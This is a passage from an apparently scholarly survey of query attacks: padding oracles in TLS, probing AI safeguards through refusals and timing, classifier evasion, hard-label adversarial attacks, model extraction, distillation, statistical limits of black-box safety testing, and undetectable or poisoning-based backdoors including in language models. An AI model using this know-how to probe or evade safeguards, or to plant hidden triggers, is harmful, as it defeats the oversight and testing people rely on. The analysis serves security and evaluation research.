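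In 2013, AlFardan and Paterson's *Lucky Thirteen* exploited a timing difference of a few hundred processor cycles. Ordinary variation in network speed easily hides a difference that small, so the attacker had to time many replies and analyse them statistically. The signal also appeared only when two bytes of padding were right, so the attacker had to begin with 65,536 combinations instead of 256. The basic attack needed about 2²³ (8.4 million) connections to recover one block, and the attacker had to be on the same local network. If the attacker knew that the secret used only the 64 characters of a common text encoding, 2¹⁹ (about 524,000) connections were enough. With malicious code running in the victim's browser, recovering a login cookie took about 8,000 connections per byte.

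AlFardan and Paterson note that adding random delays to the replies does not help much, because an attacker can average them out by taking more samples, as with the unreliable answers in the previous section.

Two years earlier, Paterson and two other cryptographers had proved that this part of TLS was secure as long as attackers could not tell why a decryption had failed. The proof was correct, but real software didn't meet its condition. Adam Langley concluded on his blog ImperialViolet (2013) that the processing had to take exactly the same time in every case. This was hard to do correctly, and in 2016 researchers found that OpenSSL's fix for Lucky Thirteen had introduced a new padding oracle.

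Bleichenbacher's attack was just as persistent. Böck, Somorovsky and Young (2018), in *Return Of Bleichenbacher's Oracle Threat (ROBOT)*, scanned the web for servers that still leaked the bit. They found such servers at 2.8% of the million most popular sites, according to their conference slides, and at 27 of the top 100, including Facebook and PayPal. To show that the attack still worked, they used it to sign a message with Facebook's private key. Many servers no longer returned distinct error messages but still leaked the bit by resetting the connection, letting it time out or sending the same alert twice. On their website, *The ROBOT Attack*, they blame the decision to keep the vulnerable padding and add increasingly complicated countermeasures, which programmers failed to implement correctly.

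The scan did not measure timing, so servers that passed it could still leak that way. Kario later found timing leaks in several widely used libraries. In one Python library, the processing times for valid and invalid messages differed by 0.6 microseconds. That was enough to decrypt a message in about nine hours on an ordinary laptop, using Bleichenbacher's original method and 163,000 queries.

### Security against chosen ciphertexts

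The lasting solution was to design ciphers to withstand attackers who can make queries. Charles Rackoff and Dan Simon had defined the strong version of this security in 1991, before Bleichenbacher's attack, building on work by Moni Naor and Moti Yung. In their definition, an attacker chooses two messages and receives an encryption of one of them. The attacker may submit any other ciphertext (encrypted message) and get back its full decryption, using earlier replies to choose each one. The cipher is secure against *adaptive chosen-ciphertext attack* if the attacker still has at most a negligible advantage over a coin toss in identifying which message was encrypted.

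A cipher that withstands an attacker with complete decryptions also withstands one who learns only whether each decryption has correct padding. The definition therefore covers every one-bit leak of this kind, including those nobody has yet thought of exploiting. Bleichenbacher pointed out that people often dismissed weaknesses to an attacker with complete decryptions as theoretical, since no real server hands them out.

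*Authenticated encryption* meets this standard for ciphers in which both sides share a key. The receiver checks an authentication tag that covers everything an attacker could alter. If the tag is wrong, the receiver rejects the message before acting on any of its contents. An attacker has practically no chance of producing a valid tag, so every altered message gets the same rejection. The attacker can predict this reply before sending the query and so learns zero bits from it.

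Vaudenay at first thought authentication was overkill. He examined several simpler repairs, including encrypting two or three times in CBC mode, and found that similar attacks still worked. He changed his mind after David Wagner found a flaw in a more promising alternative.

An encryption scheme based on a sound definition of security can still be broken if it is implemented carelessly. Its designers intended OAEP to resist chosen-ciphertext attacks, but Manger broke implementations that revealed which of two internal checks had failed. Bleichenbacher had warned about this gap between decryption and the integrity check.

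Websites were also slow to adopt TLS 1.2, which offered authenticated encryption. AlFardan and Paterson cite a January 2013 survey of 200,000 websites in which only 11.4% supported that version. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, removed RSA key exchange and CBC encryption.

For software that has to keep the old RSA padding, Kario recommends *implicit rejection*. If the padding is wrong, the software returns a random-looking message instead of an error, and the same input always produces the same message. The attacker cannot tell this message from a real decryption. When Mozilla adopted this method for the library Firefox uses, the timing difference fell from about 5 microseconds to 60 nanoseconds. Kario traced the remaining difference to the library's arithmetic on large numbers.

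### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI safeguard that replies "blocked" or "not blocked" resembles a padding oracle in some ways. One bit per query can be enough for an attacker, and it may leak through something the designers did not think of as output. For example, a provider might send the same refusal whichever of its filters blocked a request. If one filter reads the request and another waits for the model's full answer, the delay could still reveal which one blocked it.

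AI safeguards can't use the fix that worked for encryption, though. Authenticated encryption can reject every altered message because honest users never send one. But people with harmful and harmless purposes both send a chatbot ordinary text, and the safeguard has to treat some of it differently. According to Manger, a system can stop a leak either by making its actions indistinguishable or by avoiding any decision that depends on the hidden content. A safeguard that refuses a request can do neither, because the refusal reveals the decision.

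A provider could imitate implicit rejection by answering harmful requests with plausible but useless text. The attacker would then have to check whether each answer was useful, which might take expertise or an experiment. Implicit rejection doesn't affect honest users in encryption, because their messages have correct padding, but a chatbot that used it would give useless answers, without warning, to every honest user whose request the safeguard wrongly flagged.

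Someone attacking a cipher has to find one exact secret value, while someone attacking a model needs only one of what may be many inputs that get past its safeguards. That makes success easier, but each attempt may reveal less. Algebra connects a cipher's every reply to its secret, which is how Vaudenay could calculate the number of queries in advance. No comparable algebra connects one prompt to the next, so a refusal of one may reveal little about the other. The query counts for ciphers therefore can't be converted into an estimate for a chatbot. To prove a safeguard secure the way cryptographers prove a cipher secure, a provider would also need an equally exact definition of a harmful answer.

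Providers have one advantage over cipher designers, which is that they can retrain a safeguard while someone is still probing it, or close the account after a flagged query (one that the safeguard marks as suspicious). A recorded encrypted message never changes, and an attacker can decrypt it years later if a server with the right key turns out to leak. Closing accounts turns the safeguard into something like Vaudenay's bomb oracle, but how well that works depends on how easily the attacker can open another account, just as the protection in TLS depended on whether the victim's software would reconnect and send the password again.

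## Finding a classifier's boundary and copying a model

Algebra links a cipher's every reply to its secret. Classifiers have no such algebra, but many have a geometry that gives some of the same help to someone querying them. A computer describes an image or an email as a list of numbers, which makes each input a point in space. Nearby points usually get the same label, so each label covers one or more regions. The border between regions with different labels is the *decision boundary*.

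Suppose a tester has one input that a filter accepts and another that it blocks. The label changes somewhere on the straight line between them, and the tester can find where by repeated halving, as with the million numbered inputs. Twenty queries are enough to locate a crossing to within a millionth of the original distance, however many numbers each input contains. If the line crosses the boundary several times, the search finds one of the crossings.

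This search needs an input of each kind to start from. It doesn't help find an isolated failure among a million inputs, because the tester has no failing input to start with. Someone probing a safeguard classifier usually has both kinds, since it's easy to think of a request it will block and a harmless one it will accept. But an arbitrary point on the boundary is of little use to an attacker, who wants an accepted input that still does what the blocked one was meant to do.

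### The cheapest change that gets through

When a filter blocks a spammer's message, the spammer wants to find the smallest change that will get it accepted. Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek formalized this problem in 2005, and *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) extended their results. The size of a change is a weighted sum of how much each feature of the message changes. The link to the shop would have a higher weight than an adjective. The spammer looks for an accepted message that differs from the original by at most 1 + ε times the smallest possible amount.

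Lowd and Meek solved this for linear classifiers, which have a flat boundary. Their method reconstructs the boundary and uses it to find the smallest change that alters the classifier's output. The number of queries is *polynomial* in the number of features, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of that number. An *exponential* number multiplies with each added feature and soon becomes too large to be practical.

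Nelson and colleagues showed that it is enough for one of the two regions, blocked or accepted, to be *convex*, even if the boundary isn't flat. A region is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A filled circle is convex, but a crescent isn't, because a line between its tips passes outside it. A linear classifier cuts space into two convex regions. If a detector accepts everything within a certain distance of normal behaviour, its accepted region is a ball, which is convex, but the blocked region surrounding the ball is not.

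If the blocked region is convex, the spammer can find out with 2D queries whether a budget of C is enough to get a message with D features past the filter. Each query uses all of C to raise or lower a single feature. If the filter blocks all 2D messages, it must also block every message that splits the budget among several features, because those messages lie between points already tested. The spammer can then narrow down the smallest sufficient budget by repeatedly halving the range of possible budgets.

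For example, if there are 1,000 features and the lowest cost is known to lie between 1 and 1,024 units, finding that cost to within 1% takes ten rounds of halving and at most 20,000 queries. A version of the method that postpones most of the checks needs at most about 16,000. Nelson and colleagues also proved that any method needs at least as many queries as there are features or rounds, whichever is larger, to guarantee success. In this example, that minimum is 1,000 queries.

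The proof of this minimum uses an opponent, much like Angluin's proof for isolated failures. Imagine a message with three features and a spammer who has made only two queries, both blocked. The two queries and the original message lie in a single plane. The blocked region might be a large ball around the original message or a thin sheet that follows the plane. A tiny change at right angles to the plane would get past the sheet, but only a large change would get past the ball. The two answers fit both shapes, so the spammer can't name a message that is sure to get through with close to the smallest change possible.

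An auditor could use the same geometry to prove that a failure is absent. If the auditor knew that the blocked region was convex, 2,000 blocked messages would prove that no change of size C or less gets through. Without that knowledge, the same results would prove nothing about any other message. It is unusual for so few queries to be able to rule out a failure completely, and here it depends on the region being convex, which queries alone don't establish.

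When only the accepted region is convex, the known method is much slower. Ignoring some smaller factors, the number of queries in each round of halving grows as the fifth power of the number of features. For 1,000 features that is about 10¹⁵ queries per round, which is impractical even though the growth is polynomial.

Even so, finding one input that evades the filter with little change is far easier than learning the whole boundary. A longer paper by the same team, *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010), cites a proof that learning a convex region in general takes exponentially many queries. In the example of the million numbered inputs with a single limit, finding the limit and copying the system take the same 20 queries. With many features, copying can take far more queries than evading, so a provider can't assume that a filter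 that is hard to copy is also hard to evade.

The theory assumes that the filter never changes and always gives the same answer to the same input. It also assumes the spammer can query any point in feature space, but a real spammer has to send an email, and there may be no email with exactly the required features. Queries that all resemble one spam message would also make the spammer's intentions easy to guess, which matters if the provider acts on flagged queries. Finally, a neural network isn't guaranteed to have a convex region on either side of its boundary.

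### Image classifiers that return only a label

Researchers have mainly used neural networks that classify images to test how well boundary search works without convexity. They take a picture that the network labels correctly and look for a slightly altered version that it labels wrongly. They commonly allow no colour value to change by more than 5% of its full range, so that the picture looks nearly the same to a person. Each picture has its own query budget.

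Shukla, Sahu and colleagues (2021) report in *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that most early methods had budgets of 10,000 or 100,000 queries. They set a limit of 1,000 queries. On ResNet-50, a widely used network, their method changed the label of 67% of pictures, compared with 10% for the better of two earlier methods. The successful searches took 46 queries on average. Like most averages in this field, this one excludes the failed searches, which were about a third of the total.

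Much of the improvement came from searching a smaller space. A colour picture for ResNet-50 contains 150,528 numbers, but neighbouring pixels tend to matter in similar ways, so Shukla and colleagues described each change as a smooth pattern determined by fewer than a thousand numbers. When they used random patterns instead in a related test, the success rate fell from 67% to 33%, even though the size of the network and the length of its answers were the same. The smooth patterns worked better because they used something the attacker already knew about images.

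Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduced the numbers further in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*. The table shows their ResNet-50 results under the 5% rule, using the better of their two variants at each budget. For comparison, it includes their tests of RayS, an older method that Shukla and colleagues mention but did not test.

| Queries allowed per picture | Labels changed by RayS | Labels changed by the 2026 method |
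|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2% | 37% |
| 50 | 16.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 25% | 66% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% |

The older method was already enough when thousands of queries were available. The progress is with fewer queries, where the 2026 method does about as well with 100 as Shukla and colleagues did with 1,000, though on different pictures. The number of queries needed also varies greatly from picture to picture. Among the successes within 1,000 queries, half took 36 or fewer, but the average was 131 because a few pictures took hundreds.

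Liu and colleagues also tested four commercial image-labelling services, from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. One variant changed the labels of 75% to 100% of pictures, using about 20 queries on average. Networks hardened by training on altered pictures resisted the attack much better. With 1,000 queries per picture, it succeeded on about half of the pictures for a hardened network trained on ordinary photographs, and on fewer than a quarter for one trained on much smaller images. RayS did nearly as well on both, so the new method's advantage mostly disappears against hardened networks.

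These counts are for an easy goal, because any wrong label is a success. In one of Shukla and colleagues' examples, the network merely mistook a studio couch for a shoe store. When they required a particular wrong label on a set of small images, the success rate was 49%, compared with 70% for any wrong label, even though they allowed changes twice as large. An attacker who wants a specific kind of help from a chatbot has a goal closer to getting a particular wrong label.

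### Why text is harder

Image attacks rely on changing pixel values by tiny amounts, but text has no halfway point between "meeting" and "invoice". Suppose two 16-word emails, one accepted and one blocked, have different words at every position. Swapping the words one at a time produces 15 emails in between, and a binary search takes four queries to find a place where the label changes. But most of these emails are gibberish, and the search ends with two odd messages that differ by one word. No smaller step is possible, so the tester can't measure how close either message is to the boundary or which way the boundary runs.

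Changing text is also more likely than changing an image to alter what the input means. A couch still looks like a couch after a 5% change in colour, but replacing one word can change what a request asks for. An input that gets past a safeguard is useful to an attacker only if it still asks for the same thing and the model answers it properly. The label "not blocked" doesn't show whether either is true, so each success needs a further check.

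The image tests assume that the same picture always gets the same label, but a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary, so a binary search needs more queries.

Most changes to a prompt don't change the label. If one rewording in a thousand does, each attempt provides about 0.011 bits of information. Most small changes to an image don't change its label either, but an attacker can first move the image to the boundary, where the two labels are about equally likely and each answer provides close to 1 bit. Attackers have no reliable way to do this with text.

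None of this sets a minimum number of queries for text. Kaneko and Baldwin's text-only attacks took about a thousand queries, fewer than most of the early image attacks were allowed. Because of these obstacles, nobody can use the image figures as either a minimum or a maximum for a chatbot.

### Copying a network exactly

An attacker who has a copy of a classifier can search the copy for failures without querying the original again. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) treated copying as a codebreaking problem, with the network's parameters as the secret key. They recovered a network of about 100,000 parameters, trained to recognise handwritten digits, in less than an hour. This took about 3 million (2²¹·⁵) queries, or 30 per parameter. For any permitted input, the copy's output differed from the original's by less than one ten-millionth.

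The network consisted of *ReLU* neurons, which add up their weighted inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As a result, a graph of the network's output is made of flat pieces joined at creases. Each crease marks the inputs at which one neuron switches on or off, and the attacker can work out that neuron's weights from the change of slope there. Once the attacker has recovered the first layer, they can calculate and remove its effect, then recover the second layer in the same way.

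The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the number and size of the network's layers, could submit any numbers as input, even ones that didn't form a recognisable picture, and received the output to 64 bits of precision. At 64 bits per answer, the counting bound is at most about one query per parameter, so an attack that uses 30 per parameter is fairly efficient.

### Copying from labels alone

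If the network returns only a label, its answers don't show the creases directly, because the label may be "dog" on both sides of one. But the decision boundary is straight within each flat piece and bends where it meets a crease, so someone who follows the boundary can detect the creases indirectly. In 2024, Carlini and colleagues showed that these bends contain enough information to recover the weights with a polynomial number of queries and polynomial computation. The best earlier attack of this kind needed exponential computation and had been tried only on networks with up to four neurons.

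Their main example was a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with 52% accuracy. It had 935,370 parameters and four hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The researchers tested the parts of the attack separately. For each layer, they assumed they had already recovered the earlier layers perfectly, and they took some measurements from inside the network that an outsider would have to obtain through queries. The experiment was good evidence that the method could work, but it didn't show how many queries an outsider would need for a network of that size.

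A year later, *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) disputed the claim that the attack is polynomial. The attack can recover a neuron only if the attacker finds inputs that switch it on and others that switch it off. Ito, Miura and Todo trained 20-layer networks on pictures of digits and clothing, then fed them random noise. For the neurons that switched least often in each layer, switches became exponentially rarer with depth, so an attacker would need exponentially more queries to see them.

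Neurons that are always off don't matter because they contribute nothing to the output. But a neuron that is always on, which Ito and colleagues call *persistent*, affects every later layer. If the attacker misses one, the estimates for the next layer are slightly wrong, and collecting more data reduces the error only up to a point.

The objection rests on a trend measured in small networks with noise as input, not on a proof for all networks. Ito and colleagues also proposed a way around it. A neuron that never switches off only multiplies and adds, so its weights can be combined with those of the next layer, and an attacker can recover the combined effect from that layer. The copy then gives the same answers as the original as long as the neuron stays on. If the neuron stays on for every input, no number of queries can reveal the separate weights, and they are not testable in Yadav and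 colleagues' sense.

In September 2026, the same three researchers carried out the complete attack on trained networks using only labels (Ito, Miura and Todo, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*). They copied four networks, each with 16 neurons per hidden layer, and recovered every neuron except those that were off for at least 99% of noise inputs. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 98.5% to 100% of 100,000 random noise inputs. These figures don't measure how well the copies agree with the originals on pictures of digits or clothes.

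The table compares these attacks with two from 2020. The parameter counts for the 2026 networks follow from the sizes of their layers.

| Year | Output per query | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Queries per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Exact number | 1 | about 100,000 | 3 million | 30 |
| 2020 | Exact number | 2 | about 4,000 | 370,000 | 92 |
| 2026 | Label, ten classes | 4 | about 13,500 | 5.3 billion | 390,000 |
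| 2026 | Label, ten classes | 6 | about 14,100 | 106 billion | 7.5 million |

At 1,000 queries per second, the smaller of the 2026 networks would take two months to copy and the larger more than three years. Hiding the numerical output therefore protects these networks much more than stricter padding checks protected encryption devices, where the worst case in Bardou and colleagues' tests was 18 million queries.

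It is unclear how long that protection will last. A label from ten classes can carry up to 3.3 bits, and the copied weights are accurate to roughly 17 binary digits, so the counting bound for the smaller network is only about 70,000 queries. The attack used about 75,000 times as many. Nearly all of them went into finding bends in the boundary, which Ito and colleagues name as the step to improve. Part of the twentyfold difference between the four-layer and six-layer networks also comes from their choice to collect 20 times as many bends for the deeper ones, without looking for the smallest number that would work.

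These methods are a long way from copying a production language model. Such a model may have hundreds of billions of parameters, and even at 30 queries each, 100 billion parameters would take 3 trillion queries. The larger problem is that production models don't meet the conditions these methods need. Users send text, so they can't submit arbitrary numbers or follow a border in tiny steps. Developers often keep the design secret. Many language models also use smooth functions instead of ReLU, so their output has no creases. Carlini and colleagues said in 2020 that the use of ReLU was the only assumption essential to their attack.

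### Imitating behaviour

Most people who want to copy a model don't need its exact weights. Carlini and colleagues distinguish *fidelity extraction*, where the goal is to reproduce a model's answers, including its mistakes, from *task accuracy extraction*, where the goal is only a model that does the same job about as well. The usual way to do the second with language models is *distillation*, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

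Distillation avoids nearly all the conditions that make exact copying impractical. The imitator doesn't need to know the original model's design, because the new model can have a different one. Ordinary prompts are enough, and random variation in the replies does little harm, since any good answer is useful for training. The new model can also learn much more from a written answer than from a label, because the answer contains the facts, the order of the steps and often the reasoning.

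The number of queries then depends on how much of the original's behaviour the imitator wants to copy, and hardly at all on how many parameters the original has. Someone who wants a model that summarises contracts can ask only about contracts. An imitator who starts from a capable model needs fewer examples still, because that model's outputs are already much like the original's. A provider can hide token probabilities and the model's reasoning, but it has to show the answers because customers pay for them.

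An imitation can also help an attacker find failures in the original. Shukla and colleagues describe attacks on image classifiers that train a substitute network, find inputs that fool it, and try them on the real target. The attacker can look inside the substitute and test it without limit, so they may need to send only a few queries to the target. Success depends on how similar the two networks are, and Liu and colleagues note that the method works much less well when the networks have different designs.

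A copy is least dependable for rare failures. Carlini and colleagues measured the quality of their copies with two numbers, ε and δ, where the outputs of the copy and the original differ by more than ε on at most a share δ of inputs. In their experiments, δ was one in a billion or zero. Distillation gives no such guarantee. A distilled copy that matches the original on 99.9% of ordinary prompts can still differ on every prompt that makes the original fail. If a failure appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, the distilled copy is unlikely to reproduce it unless one of the queries contained that phrase.

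## Why rare or hidden failures can defeat testing

A failure that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase is unlikely to show up in a copy of the model and is just as hard to find in the original. Until a query contains the phrase, every answer looks normal, so the tester can't learn from the answers what to try next. The number of queries needed then depends mainly on how often the tester's inputs trigger the failure. They may trigger it far less often than real users' inputs do.

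### How many tests it takes to see one failure

Suppose a failure occurs on a share e of test inputs, and the tester picks inputs at random. One query misses the failure with probability 1 − e, so m independent queries all miss it with probability (1 − e)ᵐ. To bring this probability down to h, the tester needs about

m = ln(1/h) / e

queries, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, h is 0.05 and ln(1/h) is almost exactly 3. A failure that occurs once in a thousand inputs therefore takes about 3,000 queries, as in the postcode audit, and one that occurs once in a million takes about 3 million.

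If a failure occurs in one in a million queries, a tester needs about 3 million queries for a 95% chance of seeing it, and 4.6 million for a 99% chance. Rarity matters much more, because a failure that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many queries. The first failure appears after a million queries on average, but a tester who stops at that point misses it 37% of the time.

The number of queries a tester needs depends on how often a query produces a failure that the tester notices. Suppose one test input in a million can cause a failure, but the chatbot fails on only a tenth of attempts at such an input and the grader recognises only half of the failures. The tester then needs 60 million queries, instead of the 3 million that would be enough if the chatbot failed on every such attempt and the grader recognised every failure.

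The same formula shows how much an auditor can conclude from tests that find no failures. If the failure rate were above 3/m, m tests would have a more than 95% chance of revealing at least one failure. An auditor who has seen none in m tests can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/m. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 clean tests, the rate could be anywhere from zero to nearly one in a thousand. Even 3 million clean tests are compatible with nearly 100 failures a day in a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day. An auditor who wants to claim a lower rate without running more tests has to extrapolate, which requires further assumptions.

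The rule also requires independent tests. An auditor who rewords each of 1,000 prompts a hundred times has 100,000 results. But if versions of the same prompt tend to pass or fail together, those results support a limit closer to 3 in 1,000 than to 3 in 100,000.

### When tests differ from real use

The rule of three applies only to inputs like those in the test. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, analyzed what happens when real inputs differ. In this analysis, an unsafe system fails when the input meets some condition, called a trigger, and otherwise behaves exactly like a safe system. The trigger is present in a share e of test inputs and a larger share d of inputs in deployment, or real use. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain little snow. A customer in a snowy region may meet snow on nearly every trip, so d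 is close to 1 even though e is tiny.

The auditor wants to estimate the system's risk, meaning the average harm per real input on a scale from 0 to 1. If a trigger input causes L more harm than an ordinary one, the unsafe system's risk is at least dL higher than the safe one's. Srivastava proved that an auditor who draws m test inputs at random will have an average error of at least

(dL / 4) × (1 − e)ᵐ

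for one of the two systems, whatever method of estimation the auditor uses.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in a million and one real input in ten, and L is 1. The table shows how slowly testing reduces the minimum error.

| Random tests | Chance that at least one contains the trigger | Minimum error for one of the two systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.025 |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.023 |
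| 1 million | 63% | 0.009 |
| 3 million | 95% | 0.001 |

If the safe system never causes harm, its risk is 0 and the unsafe system's is 0.1. About nine times in ten, 100,000 tests contain no trigger. The two systems then produce identical results, so the auditor has to give both the same estimate. An estimate of 0 is off by 0.1 for the unsafe system, and an estimate of 0.05 is off by 0.05 for both. A sharper version of Srivastava's argument raises the minimum error from 0.023 to 0.045.

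If the auditor drew inputs from real use instead, 29 tests would be enough to catch the unsafe system with 95% probability, so the difficulty comes entirely from the choice of test inputs. The theorem assumes a gap between e and d, so it doesn't show how often real systems have one. It also doesn't cover testers who choose their own inputs, such as a tester who thinks of snow and can add it to the tests.

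### Triggers placed at random

For adaptive testers, Srivastava imagines triggers scattered at random. A function gives every possible input a random-looking number between 0 and 1, and inputs with numbers below e are triggers. The tester doesn't know the function and can't learn anything about untried inputs from normal answers to earlier queries, so every new input has the same chance e of being a trigger. The chance that at least one of m queries hits a trigger is therefore at most m × e. With one trigger per million inputs, 100,000 queries have at most a 10% chance of hitting one, practically the same as for random tests.

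The function's values must be independent in groups of m, not just in pairs. Otherwise, the tester might be able to predict the next answer by combining several earlier ones. A polynomial with m random coefficients is enough because, in the finite number system that Srivastava uses, knowing its values at m − 1 points gives no information about its value at any other point.

The argument resembles Angluin's proof for an isolated failure, with random placement instead of an opponent.

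The limit of m × e is sound, but Srivastava's theorem based on it proves less than it may seem to. The theorem's minimum for the auditor's error is (eL/4)(1 − me), which is about 0.0000002 for the numbers above, a hundred-thousandth of the minimum for random tests. An auditor who ran no tests and reported zero risk would be wrong by only one in a million on average. As Srivastava notes, triggers placed at random make up the same tiny share of real inputs as of test inputs, on average. A one-in-a-million risk may still matter to a service with 100 million requests a day, but random placement doesn't explain how a system could look safe in tests and fail on a tenth of real requests.

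### Failures that cluster

Srivastava acknowledges that these are worst cases and may not describe typical trained models. Models tend to treat similar inputs alike, so ordinary failures are likely to share a topic, a language or a style. Several defences against planted triggers depend on such similarities. Some look for groups of inputs that cause similar activity inside the model, and others check whether small changes to an input alter the answer. Neither approach works against randomly placed triggers, because an input next to a trigger is no more likely than any other input to be a trigger.

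Clustering doesn't help much, though, until the tester has some idea where the cluster is. Suppose a million possible requests fall into 1,000 equally large topics, and a chatbot fails on a tenth of the requests in one topic and on none of the others. The overall failure rate is one in 10,000, so random testing takes about 30,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Testing the topics one by one is hardly better, since 29 queries for each topic add up to 29,000. A tester who already suspects the right topic needs only 29 queries. After the first failure, finding others in the same topic takes about ten queries each.

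If the chatbot's answers became slightly careless on topics near the cluster, a tester could follow those signs to the failure. Srivastava's theorems rule this out by assuming that the system behaves normally on every input that isn't a trigger. An extension in the paper is meant to cover triggers that only partly change the system's answers, but it contains a mistake. For triggers that change the answers completely, its formula for adaptive testers gives a minimum error of zero when it should give the original bound.

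### Secret triggers

If a trigger is common in real use but almost absent from a careful tester's tests, real inputs probably contain something the tester doesn't know about. For example, suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a random 128-bit password, and someone who knows the password adds it to every real request. Then d is 1, but a tester who made a trillion guesses a second for a century would have about one chance in 10¹⁷ of finding it.

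Srivastava creates the same gap with a *trapdoor one-way function*, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret key. Each input contains two numbers and is a trigger if applying the function to the second number gives the first. Someone with the key can find a matching second number for any first number. The proof also requires that the tester can't compute the function, because otherwise the tester could make a trigger by picking any second number and calculating the first.

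The cryptography adds little once the function itself has to be secret, because a plain password produces the same gap without any unproven assumption. The large gap comes from the secret, although Srivastava attributes it to the tester's limited computing power. An auditor who could replay one logged request from real use would immediately trigger the failure in either design.

### Backdoors that queries can't reveal

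A *backdoor* is a trigger that someone deliberately builds into a model. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide one even from a tester who knows how it works. In the paper's example, a bank hires a company to train a model that decides on loans. The company keeps a key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

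The method uses *digital signatures*, codes that prove who wrote a message. Only someone with a secret key can produce a valid signature, but anyone can check it with a public key. The company builds this check into the model, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor decides the output. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, so the model is as accurate as before on the bank's test data.

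Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient algorithm can find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, even if it can query both. "Efficient" means running in polynomial time, which covers any number of queries a tester could realistically make. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help, because a signature for one message isn't valid for another. The method works for any classifier and assumes only that there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of cryptography relies on them.

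Goldwasser and colleagues showed that a trainer can also prevent the bank from destroying the backdoor through further training. By adding one layer, the trainer can convert any network into one that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

Someone who can read the model's weights might notice the signature check, even though they couldn't produce a valid signature. For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid the backdoor from people who have all the weights and the training data. Each network has one hidden layer with randomly chosen weights. The trainer follows the agreed procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers, which look normal but contain a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving problems that cryptographers assume to be hard, which involve lattices (regular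 grids of points in many dimensions) for one network and finding a sparse signal in random data for the other. This backdoor is easier to steal than the signature backdoor, because the trainer activates it by adding the same key to every input, and anyone who sees one example can learn the key.

An undetectable backdoor may give its owner little advantage. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that people without the key can outperform the owner of the lattice-based backdoor at finding small changes that fool the model. Their stronger backdoor, designed for deeper networks, lets its owner find very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without the key can find such inputs in a practical amount of time. Even unlimited computing power isn't enough to reliably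 distinguish the weights of a backdoored network from those of a network without the backdoor. But the backdoor requires a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, which language models don't normally have.

A user can sometimes disable a backdoor without detecting it. In a method that Goldwasser and colleagues analysed, the user adds random noise to an input several times and averages the model's answers. This cancels the effect of any change to the input that is much smaller than the noise. A trainer who knows how much noise to expect can get around this defence with a backdoor that relies on larger changes.

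All these proofs concern what a dishonest trainer could do. They don't show that anyone has done it, and there is no reason to expect an accidental failure to be so well hidden.

### Looking inside the model

Some backdoors are easier to reconstruct because of how they got into the model. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attackers who can install a trigger only through the labels of examples in the training data. For the backdoor to work, the training process has to learn the trigger from those examples. A defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples as the training process used can learn the trigger the same way. A trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard to install by this method. In Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, no backdoor both worked well and resisted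 reconstruction. This argument doesn't apply to the backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues designed, because their trainer tampers directly with the weights or the random numbers used in training.

Kaneko's defender starts with examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, which a tester searching for a rare failure lacks. Kaneko treats getting those examples as a separate problem, which an attacker can make harder by keeping triggers rare. According to *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024), even a defender with full access cannot defend models complex enough to support obfuscation if computing power is limited. Obfuscation means rewriting a program so that nobody can work out how it operates.

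Srivastava's theorem about white-box testing also assumes the auditor already has much of what they need. It relies on a *probe*, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. The auditor must have inputs from real use and must know how often the probe is right, which is hard to measure without examples of the trigger. But an auditor with real inputs could instead score the model's answers to them and take the average. About 18,400 answers would be enough to estimate the risk to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. With a probe that is right 90% of the time, Srivastava's formula requires about 1.5 million real inputs and as many test inputs.

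The estimate is also wrong, because the proof drops a factor in its last step. Suppose a tenth of real inputs contain the trigger, and the system fails on all of those and no others, so the true risk is 0.1. With the same probe, Srivastava's method estimates the risk as 0.012, however much data the auditor collects. A good probe could still help by picking out the inputs most worth checking, but the theorem doesn't show how many queries that would save.

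### Models that suspect a test

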